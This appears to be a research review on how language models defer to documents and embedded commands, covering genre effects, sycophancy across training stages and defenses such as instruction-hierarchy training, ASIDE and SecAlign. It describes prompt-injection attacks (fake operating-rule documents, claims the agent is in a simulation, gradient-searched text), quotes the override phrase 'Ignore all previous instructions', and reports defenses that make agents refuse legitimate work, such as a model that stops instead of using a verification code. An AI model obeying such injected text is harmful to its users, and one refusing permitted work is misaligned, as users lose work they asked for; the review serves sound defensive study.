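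Dziemian and colleagues also looked for successful attacks that worked in several scenarios with only minor changes. One group of 11 attacks imitated formal documents that announced new operating rules and declared the old ones void. These attacks succeeded in 8 scenarios and against 5 models, but all came from one participant. A larger group of 63 attacks told the agent it was in a simulation, and succeeded in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. The researchers formed these groups only from successful attacks, so the counts can't be used to work out how often a formal document fails.

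## How to test whether pretraining is the cause

Some agents obey a command more readily in a README than in a data file, but those agents had all gone through both pretraining and post-training. Finding out which stage is responsible requires a measure that also works on base models, and experiments that separately vary the training, how the text is delivered and the pretraining data. Researchers have made several of these comparisons with named sources and embedded commands, but not with licenses, policy pages or docstrings.

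### A formula for the genre effect

The genre effect is the change in the log-odds of believing or following a text when only its genre changes:

$$G = \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$$

Here *p*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the model believes or follows the text in genre *g*, and *p*<sub>r</sub> is the same probability in a reference genre, such as a plain note. The content, delivery and position stay fixed. A positive value means genre *g* has more authority than the reference.

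Suppose an experimenter puts the same command in a README and in a plain note, and runs each document 100 times on a base model and on its post-trained version. The counts in this table are invented.

| Model | Obeys the README | Obeys the note | Difference | Genre effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points | 0.8 |
| Post-trained | 10 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 6 points | 0.9 |

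Log-odds are infinite when a model always or never obeys, so the calculation adds 0.5 to the count of each outcome. For the base model, the effect is log(60.5/40.5) − log(40.5/60.5), or about 0.8, which means the README multiplies the odds of obedience by about 2.2. Post-training seems to have removed most of the effect when it is measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the effect stayed about the same while the model became much less obedient overall. The post-trained model obeyed so rarely that the 95 percent confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.2 to 2.1, so the experimenter would need more trials.

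There is some evidence that log-odds are the right scale. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a professor, a friend or a dog. The average shift in log-odds was roughly the same whether the model had given the hinted answer a probability of 10 or 90 percent before the hint. Answers to some questions were much easier to influence than others, whoever gave the hint, so a test of genre should put every command in every genre.

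They also split the final shift into parts, and the same arithmetic works for genre:

$$G_{\text{post}} = G_{\text{base}} + T_g - T_r$$

*T*<sub>g</sub> is the change that post-training makes to the log-odds for text in genre *g*, and *T*<sub>r</sub> is the change for the reference. In the invented example, post-training lowers the log-odds by 2.6 for the README and 2.7 for the note, which gives 0.8 − 2.6 + 2.7 = 0.9. The equation is true by definition and can't explain why training changed either number, but it keeps a general loss of obedience from looking like a change in the genre effect.

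### Confounds and controls

A README usually differs from a data file in many ways besides genre. The table lists the main ones.

| Confound | Control |
|---|---|
| File name or body | Cross the two, so that README text also appears under a data file's name and the reverse |
| Number of commands | Put one command in each document and fill the rest with description |
| Length | Match the number of tokens, using filler that suits each genre |
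| Position | Put the command at the same token position, and vary the order of the files |
| Task relevance | Include tasks in which the table holds the instructions and the README is background |
| Whether the model read the text | Put the full text in the prompt, then check that the model can answer a question about it |

Supplying a file's text directly controls for reading better than counting only the runs in which an agent opened the file, because an agent may open a README and a data table in different circumstances. However, supplying the text doesn't test which files the agent would choose to open.

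How plausible the command is in each genre is the hardest thing to hold constant. One remedy is to use several commands, including some that would be equally strange in every genre, and report the effect for each.

### How large an effect has to be

Models also respond to formatting that has nothing to do with genre. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details such as spacing and separators and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme result from an old model, but researchers still allow for the problem. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), for example, tests every checkpoint with three prompt templates and reports the spread.

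To test the effect of genre, the experimenter could write perhaps ten versions of the README that differ only in bullets, spacing and heading style, and do the same for the note. The differences between READMEs give the noise level. If two of them differ by 0.7 in log-odds, a difference of 0.8 between one README and one note is weak evidence. The average difference between the two genres has to be clearly larger than the differences that result from shuffling the genre labels among the versions.

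A placebo can show how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that a note saying a verified source endorsed a wrong answer flipped 45 to 88 percent of correct answers in seven of eight models. A placebo note in the same format flipped at most 2.9 percent in the open models they tested. But a placebo without the suggested answer can miss a large part of the effect, because merely reading an answer makes a model more likely to give it.

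### Measuring belief and obedience in a base model

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a request to follow a file's instructions by writing more instructions. Whether the model believes a document is easier to measure than whether it follows one. The experimenter can put the document before a multiple-choice question, end the prompt with "Answer:", and read the probability of each letter. This test doesn't require a conversation, so it works on both base and post-trained models.

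To test obedience, an experimenter could prompt the model with an unfinished record of a developer at work. In the record, the developer opens a README that says to run the setup script, and the text stops where the developer would type the next command. The experimenter would compare the probability of the setup command with that of a reasonable alternative, then repeat the comparison with the same instruction in a plain note. This measures whether the model expects people to obey the document. A genre prior for commands would consist of that expectation, but a finished agent may act differently, so it should also be tested with real tools.

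A base model's lack of preference is informative only if the model can do the task. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on a labeling task at every checkpoint, so its results couldn't show when the ability developed. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave base models plain "User" and "Assistant" lines and marked the checkpoints that failed a test with known answers. They also included a control remark that applied no pressure. This control was essential because, at the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned its supposed earlier verdict 46 percent of the time after such a remark.

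### Base and post-trained models on source trust

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of where source preferences come from. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Each family had a base model and at least one post-trained descendant. Before a multiple-choice question that the model could answer correctly on its own, the researchers placed a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B".

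They measured how far the sentence reduced the model's preference for the correct answer:

$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

Here *a* is the correct answer, *x* is the wrong answer in the sentence, and *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>s</sub> are the probabilities without and with the sentence. If adding the sentence takes the correct answer from 20 times as probable as the wrong one to twice as probable, the push is log 10, or about 2.3, even though the model's answer stays the same.

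Post-training made the models' preference for their own answers 2 to 20 times as large, measured in log-odds. A post-trained model can therefore change its answer less often even when it gives the suggestion just as much weight. In that case, a researcher who only counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that post-training had weakened the preference for a source.

Yao and colleagues selected ten pairs of sentences, such as one mentioning a professor and one mentioning a stranger who is usually wrong. They checked whether each base model ranked the two sentences in the same order as the released model trained from it. Across four sets of questions, the two models' rankings matched in 196 of 200 cases. The researchers conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

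This is good evidence for a ranking in base models, but only some of the 196 cases concern sources, because only three of the ten comparisons are between different speakers. The others compare stronger wording with weaker wording, or a claim that B is the answer with a sentence that only lists B as an option. The sentence closest to citing a document, "A note lying on the desk states the answer is" B, was in the full set but not in any of the ten comparisons.

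In the base models, the professor's claim pushed the answer toward an option about one unit more than a bare mention of the option did. Post-training raised this difference to two to four units in the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models but left it about the same in the Llama family. Base models also gave a stranger described as usually wrong about as much weight as a bare mention, and only the post-trained models gave the stranger less. If genre works similarly, pretraining might determine how the genres rank, and post-training might determine much of the difference in strength between them.

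The results were different when the user challenged an answer by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could do the task mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base. So a preference measured in a single prompt may have a different origin from one that appears only in conversation.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer or a distracting fact, and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. The Llama base model switched 11 times and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. Three other base models also switched less than 4 percent as often as their post-trained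 versions. Only Qwen's base model switched more often than its post-trained version, possibly because Qwen's developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter and generate pretraining data.

The teams disagree partly because one counted how often a cue switched the model's answer and the other measured how strongly the cue pushed the model toward an answer. The counts also include only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that handled the prompt format badly would have had few chances to switch. But Yao and colleagues found the base models' preferences in both plain and chat formats, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two teams used several of the same models, so running both sets of prompts on them with both measures would be an easy way to settle the matter.

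Gupta and colleagues also devised a way to study base models that rarely switch their answers in response to a cue. They grouped questions by whether the post-trained model had switched, gave them to the base model with the cue, and trained a probe to predict the group from the base model's activations. To account for differences in question difficulty, they repeated this without the cue. The cue improved the probe's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four base models that rarely switched. The same method could detect an effect of genre on a base model's activations even if its answers don't change.

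### Writing a false claim as a passage

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) varied the form of a claim, which is closer to genre than the speaker is. Three pairs of models were given a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either as one sentence or as a short passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim, in percent.

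| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, post-trained | Passage, base | Passage, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Base models already accepted the passage more readily than the sentence, so post-training didn't create the difference. Whether post-training increased it depends on how the difference is measured. For Llama, the gap more than doubled in percentage points, from 31 to 69, but rose only from about 3.3 to 4.1 in log-odds. The passage was also longer, repeated the claim and added details, so the comparison lacks several of the controls needed to show a genre effect.

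Before and after post-training, mostly the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) controlled whether the models relied on the prompt or on their own knowledge. Pandere and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training adjusted a mechanism that had formed during pretraining.

### Base and post-trained models on embedded commands

The available comparisons of base and post-trained models give opposite results for commands. In one, Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and its base model with the same prompts. The base model obeyed 65 percent of injected commands and the post-trained model obeyed 28 percent. A probe detected the attacks perfectly in both models. Pretraining had therefore taught the model to distinguish attacks from ordinary questions, and post-training taught it to obey them less.

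In *Render Before Reading* (2026), on the other hand, instruction tuning raised the success rate of attack commands delivered as text by 66.6 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 76.2 points for InternVL3.5-1B. An attack succeeded if the model called a particular function. Base models have had less practice at this, so many of them may have failed at the attacker's task without resisting it. The attacks on Qwen3-4B were in the user's message and only required the model to abandon its role as a customer service agent, which even a base model can do by continuing the text. Neither study changed the kind of document around a command, so neither measured a genre effect.

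### Following a model through training

A base model may have learned from more than raw text, because many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a stage that adds selected data, often including instructions and answers. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints along 30 training paths in 10 model families and measured how much a user's opposing opinion increased the chance that a model would abandon its verdict. In OLMo-3 7B, this effect grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, when instruction data was introduced. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points with supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers. K2-Horizon 3.7B already showed the effect at its first public checkpoint.

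An experimenter should measure the genre effect before mid-training, after it, and after each stage of post-training. Without separate tests, the experimenter could attribute the effect to the wrong stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. In the three model families studied, models had at least 92 percent of their later sycophancy score before training with human preferences began, although researchers often blame sycophancy on that training.

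The OLMo models are well suited to this because their developers released the checkpoints and the training data. Pythia also has public checkpoints, but *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excludes Pythia models below 410 million parameters for poor performance. Neighboring checkpoints can differ greatly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3 32B arithmetic problems after examples whose answers happened to count upward. It solved 81 percent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common tests were stable over the same period. A genre effect at one checkpoint could be equally short-lived, so an experimenter needs to test several checkpoints from each stage.

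A base model and a finished agent could also have the same average preference for READMEs but follow different ones. Huang and Cai found that a base model's behavior predicted little about which questions its released version would yield on, while the checkpoint just before release predicted most of it.

### Moving the file and changing the corpus

To separate delivery from genre, an experimenter can put the same README and the same note in both a user message and tool output, which gives four conditions. If the README keeps its advantage in both places, the role label can't explain it. If both documents gain equally in the user message, delivery matters but doesn't create the genre effect. If the README has an advantage only in the user message, the two causes interact. Testing CLAUDE.md this way would add the condition missing from Xu and Wu's experiment.

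The most direct test is to change the training data and retrain the model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this with a single word in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Starting an answer with "Okay" makes the OLMo-3 7B base model reason at length, and "Okay" opens most of the synthetic reasoning examples in its mid-training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of that data and retrained the model from the same earlier checkpoint, with the same data order and random seed. When they made answers begin with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2 percent on a mathematics test, and a model trained on the original data scored 2.4 percent.

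"Okay" still worked as well as before, because the model had learned its association earlier. It stopped working only when the researchers put it in front of questions in the training data, and accuracy then fell to 0.2 percent. Removing a genre's reliable examples late in pretraining may likewise fail to remove its authority. An experimenter would have to train from scratch or add examples in which the genre is unreliable.

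To test the effect of genre, an experimenter could invent two document layouts and build two corpora that contain the same commands equally often. In the first corpus, developers carry out 90 percent of the commands in layout A and 10 percent of those in layout B. The second corpus reverses the rates. The experimenter then trains small models on each corpus and tests them on new commands. To study belief, the experimenter would vary how often other documents confirm the claims made in each layout.

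| Test | Result that supports pretraining | Result that supports another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Base and post-trained versions | A capable base model already has the effect | The effect appears only after post-training |
| Open checkpoints | The effect grows before instruction data enters | It jumps when instruction data enters |
| User message and tool output | The effect is the same in both, in the base model too | It appears in only one of them |
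| Altered corpora | The preference follows the altered rates | The preference ignores them |

If experiments with altered corpora succeed, they would show that pretraining can produce a genre effect. To show that pretraining produced the effect in existing models, researchers would also have to find the same pattern in real training data.

### Finding genres in training data

Fan and colleagues took their coarse topic and format labels from WebOrganizer, a set of classifiers that Wettig and colleagues published in 2025. Linguists instead divide text into registers, which are varieties of language suited to a situation. Myntti and colleagues, for example, compared news, opinion and instructions. Either system could help researchers count how often each kind of page agrees with others, or how often someone follows its commands.

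Both systems were designed for web pages, and a docstring is only part of a file. In software projects, file names identify most licenses and READMEs, and a program can extract docstrings from code. Classifiers also tend to confuse genre with subject, which is a problem for licenses because nearly every license is about copyright.

To build a probe for genre, an experimenter could insert an identical sentence, such as "Run the setup script before changing anything", at the same position in READMEs, policy pages, docstrings and tables about the same project. The probe would use only the activations at that sentence's tokens, so it could identify the genre only from what the model had carried over from the surrounding document. Testing it on new projects and unfamiliar layouts would show whether it had learned more than a few headings. The Qwen3-4B result shows that a model can represent a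 distinction perfectly before and after post-training but change how it acts on that distinction, so the probe would count as evidence of authority only if its output predicted the measured genre effect.

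## Whether training can change what models defer to

If a model learns in pretraining which kinds of document to trust, later training may be able to change that. The clearest evidence is about what models believe, because an experimenter can control which documents agree with each other and then measure which claims the model accepts.

### Reversing a preference for newspapers

Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B favored facts from newspaper-style biographies over contradictory ones from novel-style biographies, then tried to undo the preference. They reused the design of their experiment with invented newspaper names, replacing the names with the two writing styles. The additional biographies, which supported one version or the other, were in a neutral style.

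When the neutral biographies supported both styles equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared and the score fell to about 50 percent. When they supported the novels nine times out of ten, the model favored the novels.

The first result is a little surprising, since equal support for newspapers and novels gives the model no reason to trust novels more than before. But equal support does show that newspapers in this data agree with other texts no more often than novels do. Further training on any data might also have weakened the old preference, but that can't explain the reversal, which depended on which of the two the other texts supported.

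How deep the change went is less clear. The test biographies came from the same templates as the training data, so the model may have learned a rule that applies only to texts like these. Li and colleagues didn't test real journalism and fiction, or check whether the new preference survived later training. They analyzed the model's internal representations only for the invented newspaper names, so the model could still have represented newspapers as more reliable while acting differently. The result fits the "Okay" experiment, in which a learned association survived until the training data contradicted it.

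### Reducing the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues wanted to stop repetition from influencing models' answers while preserving the models' preference for some sources over others. The models they tested favored government agencies over social media users, but lost this preference when the user's table appeared twice. Instructions to ignore repetition helped only partly, so the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to answer as it would have if nothing had been repeated.

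They used two copies of the model. The teacher stays fixed and sees each conflicting table once. The student, which they train, sees the same prompt both with and without a repeated table. Suppose the teacher gives the agency's date a probability of 0.6, and the repeated table lowers the student's probability to 0.3. Training pushes the student back toward 0.6. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

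$$L = \lambda\, D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

Here *U* is the prompt without repetition, *R* is the prompt with it, and *f*<sub>t</sub> and *f*<sub>s</sub> are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second removes the effect of repetition. With *λ* at 0.2, the second term counts four times as much as the first. The target is the model's own earlier answers, so nobody has to decide which source deserves trust.

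The training data covered 12 fictional subjects, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers then tested the model on 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as sources. The table shows results in points of the source preference score, averaged over seven training runs.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
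| Shift caused by repeating the claim with no source | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift caused by repeating the social media claim | 33.2 | 7.2 |

After training, repetition had up to 79.2 percent less effect, and the model kept at least 72.5 percent of its original preferences. But its preference for government sources over social media nearly tripled. The figures after training also reflect a prompt asking the model to consider credibility, so they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

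A model that learns to discount repeated text may also discount real corroboration. Two users named above a single table had never influenced the model much, and after training it treated two users with separate tables more like that case. This is correct if the second user copied the first, but not if the second user is an independent witness. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would also work in a setting as simple as theirs.

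All the tables had the same format, so the experiment provides no evidence about genre. But the method could be adapted to genre. The teacher would see a claim in a plain note, the student would see the same claim in a policy page, and training would bring their answers together.

### Rewarding models for respecting roles

Instruction-hierarchy training aims to change what models obey. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a recent version from OpenAI, whose hierarchy now has a developer role between the system and user roles. They define the correct behavior by going down the ranking and keeping only the responses that remain acceptable:

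$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \varnothing \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*C*<sub>i</sub> is the set of responses that satisfy role *i*'s instructions, and *B*<sub>i</sub> is the set still acceptable after taking that role into account. Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format. If the user asks for the word "kiwi", a response can satisfy both messages. If the user asks for ordinary prose instead, no response can, so the model should ignore the user's request.

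Taken literally, this rule would also require an agent to follow an instruction in a README to upload a private file, unless a higher-ranking message prohibited it. The definition works for documents only if we also assume something about what the user wants.

Each training task has a higher-ranking message, a gap for a lower-ranking one, and a short Python program that grades the response. For example, the system message might require the word "kiwi" in every response. A second language model, without safety guardrails, then writes a user message to make the model in training leave the word out. It tries the message on that model, reads the grade, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times and earns a reward for each response that the program grades as obeying the system message.

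OpenAI writes the tasks so that a program can check the answers, because a language model acting as judge could be fooled. The tasks are also easy apart from the conflict, because a model could fail hard tasks for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy.

A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing whenever a message mentions a password. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which the system message says the password isn't confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these tasks, robustness was slightly higher (95.7 percent instead of 94.1), but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1 and helpfulness fell from 77.3 to 61.3.

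The table shows results for GPT-5-Mini, a small model from 2025, before and after training.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Resistance to OpenAI's fixed set of injections against agents | 44 | 100 |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88 | 91 |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Chat comparisons won against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71 | 66 |

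The human attackers could revise their messages and earned a bonus for each success. They made 52 attempts per task on average against the trained model and 33 against the original. When a second copy of the trained model checked each response, the attackers succeeded on 7.1 percent of tasks. But when the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacking model's success rate kept climbing.

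*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tasks leave out an important kind of conflict. The paper divides a task into goals, such as summarizing a paper, and constraints, such as using exactly three bullets. Existing training sets include conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but not between two goals. The researchers therefore wrote 9,544 examples in which two messages each tell the model to process the other. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks it to swap the upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response puts the user's request inside the tags without carrying it out.

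Conflict resistance is a model's performance with a conflict divided by its performance without one. Training raised it by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B on four sets of tests unlike the training examples. General performance changed little, rising 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B and falling 1.1 points for Gemma4-12B.

In one of their cases, a user asks Qwen3.5-9B to analyze a project whose README includes an instruction to run an installation command. Before training, the model tried to run the installer. Afterward, it summarized the project and asked the user before running anything, which is close to what OpenAI's Model Spec recommends for instructions that could have serious side effects. But this is a single example, and the researchers didn't test the same command in another kind of file. A user who had asked for help installing the project would have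 wanted the model to run the installer.

### Marking data inside the model

Role labels appear only at the edges of a message, so the model has to work out from context which role each word belongs to. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead mark every token. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. If the token is part of an instruction, ASIDE leaves the embedding alone. If the token is data, ASIDE takes the numbers two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

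$$(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow (-x_2,\ x_1)$$

The word "delete" therefore has one embedding in a user's request and another in an opened file. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs some training to use it. Zverev and colleagues trained base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and responses, none of them attacks. They gave the comparison models special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which text was instructions and which was data.

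The ASIDE paper tested separation by placing an unrelated instruction once among the instructions and once in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case but not in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 points in Llama 2 7B and 44.1 points in Mistral 7B, and the gains for the other four models fell between these. On a test with commands hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent. It fell less on a harder set, from 45 to 36 percent, and didn't change on one set of direct attacks.

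To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave an injected command the embeddings of an instruction but left the command in the data. The model then followed the command almost twice as often. This is better evidence than a probe offers, because changing the marker changed what the model did.

ASIDE requires the software to decide in advance which text is data, and its experiments covered only single exchanges. ASIDE would apply the same rotation to a README and a table of customer remarks, which would weaken commands in both without helping the model tell the two documents apart. Zverev and colleagues note that further rotations could represent more levels of authority. Documentation could have its own rotation, but an attacker who can edit the README would then gain the authority that rotation represents.

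### Training on preferred responses

*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to injection as a preference that a model can learn from pairs of responses. In a typical example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish named in the data, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred response is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is about yoga. Training minimizes a loss *L* that depends on *g*, the change it has made to the log-probability of each response:

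$$g(y) = \log p(y) - \log p_0(y), \qquad L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(a) - g(b)]\big)$$

Here *a* is the preferred response and *b* the rejected one. The model being trained assigns probability *p*(*y*) to a response *y* to the prompt, and a fixed copy from before training assigns it *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*). The function *σ* maps any number to a value between zero and one, and *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls as the probability of the recipe relative to the answer about yoga rises above its starting value.

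When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original method to Llama 3.3 70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the model's completion rate on AgentDojo, a set of office and everyday tasks for agents, fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. The method had earlier been reported to cause almost no loss of ability.

One cause was that the attacks in the training data always came at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In an agent, that is often the user's request. When a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply. Chen and colleagues moved about half the attacks to the beginning of the data. They also used the model's own earlier responses as training examples, so that it wouldn't learn another model's style along with the defense.

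With both changes, the completion rate on AgentDojo was 84.5 percent, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7 percent for the undefended model to 1.9 percent. The higher completion rate was specific to this model, which had often failed to call its tools properly before training. Results for Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, are more typical. Its completion rate fell from 89.7 to 87.6 percent and its attack success rate from 26.7 to 2.2 percent.

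The defense is much weaker against an attacker who can inspect the model. One such attack uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. On a test without agents, this attack succeeded 47.1 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model and 98.1 percent of the time against the undefended model.

### Shortcuts and familiar attacks

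The empty reply shows how a model can do well in training by learning a cue that usually goes with a role, such as position, instead of the role itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, looked for such shortcuts by training Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples and testing it on attacks.

The first shortcut involved the type of task. The model followed a user's request to check grammar, even though the system message had told it only to check for a password. Tasks like grammar checking had appeared as system instructions in training, so the model seemed to treat them as authoritative wherever they appeared. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the model's resistance to one set of attacks from 33 to 96 percent.

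After this fix, the model relied on closeness to the start of the prompt. Putting a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main system instruction reduced its accuracy on a simple attack from 100 to below 50 percent. Adding blank tokens instead had a similar effect, so distance mattered, not just the meaning of the added sentences.

The researchers argue that patching shortcuts one at a time would never end, and that the difference between roles has to be easier to detect. Models number every token by position, so the researchers left a gap of several hundred in the numbering between the system and user messages. In the version of Llama trained without swapped examples, this raised resistance to the same attacks from 33 to 62 percent but lowered resistance to another set from 90 to 85 percent.

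A related worry is that models learn to recognize the wording of an attack rather than who sent it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on *The Instruction Hierarchy*, then told it to ignore its constraints and give users what they ask for. This instruction is an attack when it comes from a user, but in the system message it comes from the party that set the constraints. The tuned model refused 99.8 percent of the time when the instruction came from a user and 99.2 percent when it was in the system message, compared with 100 and 74 percent for the original model. Refusing may be reasonable when a system message contradicts itself, but training nearly erased the original model's distinction between the two roles.

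*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) compared two wordings of a hidden instruction to give a particular answer to a trivia question. One was a plain request, and the other began "Ignore all previous instructions". The table shows how often models gave the hidden answer.

| Model | Plain wording (%) | Override wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 59.6 |
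| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Both wordings came from the same source, so a model that judged only by source should have treated them alike. Graves suggests that Opus and GPT-5.2 learned to resist the language of explicit attacks, while Sonnet responded to a more forceful command. The difference for Haiku wasn't statistically significant.

Sonnet's result may be misleading, however. Every trial with the override wording included a full explanation of how to read the hidden text. The plain wording also appeared in trials with a partial explanation or none, and models almost never found the text without an explanation. The published averages appear to combine all these trials. If each level of explanation had equally many trials, Sonnet's compliance with the plain wording would be about 63 to 66 percent when it had some explanation, higher than its 59.6 percent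 with the override wording. The same correction makes the drops for Opus and GPT-5.2 larger. The test therefore supports the idea that some models recognize familiar attacks, but is weak evidence that override wording makes Sonnet more obedient.

Attacks don't need typical attack phrases. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause and contain no such phrases. The detector Prompt Guard 2 could barely tell the emails apart, with an AUROC of 0.59. When the user had authorized only reading, SecAlign training made the model more likely to send something anyway. A rule separating instructions from data doesn't determine whether an action is appropriate, because that depends on what the user has permitted.

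Defenders can answer some of these objections. ASIDE's training data contains no attacks, so its models can't have memorized any from it. Chen and colleagues train on conflicting goals, and an instruction the model should follow in one example appears in another example's user message as text to process, so the model can't tell from wording alone which instruction has authority. The swapped examples that helped against the task shortcut work in much the same way. However, the system message still comes first in Chen and colleagues' examples, so the model could still use position as a cue.

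Meta-SecAlign tests whether its model ignores anything that looks like an instruction. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the model did so correctly 78.9 percent of the time, up from 19.8 percent before training. In news articles with several injected commands blended into the text, attacks succeeded 52.9 percent of the time before training and never afterward. These results make that shortcut less likely, but they don't resolve the objection about permission.

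### The cost of ignoring documents

An agent that never acts on what it reads is hard to hijack but often useless. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows how often agents completed the tasks without an attack and how often attacks succeeded.

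| Defense | Model | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| ProtectAI, a filter | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| PIGuard, a filter | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL, a fixed plan | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 55.0 | 9.0 |

The two filters removed helpful instructions along with harmful ones. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything, so it fails when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Its score of zero is due as much to this inflexibility as to its treating documents as untrusted. The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking for confirmation, which ruled out the middle course of checking with the user.

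Meta-SecAlign did far better than the filters, and better than its own undefended model. But other defensive training has made models too reluctant to act. *RAISED* (2026) describes a model that was instructed to complete a password change. Before defensive training, the model retrieved the verification code with its tools and finished the task. Afterward, it stopped and asked the user for the code. *RAISED* attributes this to training that constantly penalizes following injected directions in tool output and gives little practice in following legitimate ones. The model still used tool output as information, so it kept epistemic deference but lost practical deference, even though the task required both.

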